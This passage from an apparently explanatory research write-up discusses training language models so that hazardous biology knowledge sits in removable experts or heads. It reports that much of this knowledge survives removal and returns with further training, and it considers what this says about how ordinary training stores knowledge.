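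But the relocation was far from complete. With the new experts removed and no cleanup done, the Qwen model kept about two thirds of its margin above guessing. To get the best result after further training, the developer also has to do that training with the new experts attached. When Jin and colleagues trained the reduced model directly, as someone who had downloaded it might, its score rose from 32.4 to 63.0, although the data contained no life-science material. Much of the knowledge had evidently remained in the other weights.

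### What this implies about ordinary training

Developers can therefore build a model with a separable part for a subject, at least up to 5 billion parameters and with a modest loss in general performance. They need special training to do so, which is some evidence that ordinary training doesn't produce such parts. If the original Qwen model had stored its knowledge of hazardous biology in a few experts, Jin and colleagues could have deleted those without adding new ones. The small networks are further evidence, since they became separable only after training with a group-sparsity penalty.

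This is not proof, because special training also puts the part in a known place. An ordinary model might contain an equally separate part that nobody has found. A direct test would be to train a copy of the Wikipedia model in the ordinary way and search it for the heads and neurons whose removal best separates biology from other subjects, using no more of them than Shilov and colleagues reserved.

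Most of these experiments also concern subjects or languages, which a program can recognize from the words in a text. Lisp comes closest to a skill in the sense used here. Reasoning and arithmetic occur in texts of every kind, so deciding which examples should update a reserved part of the model is much harder. Cloud and colleagues add that some abilities inherently overlap. Much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology, so removing all of it would also remove some ordinary biology, whichever weights are chosen.
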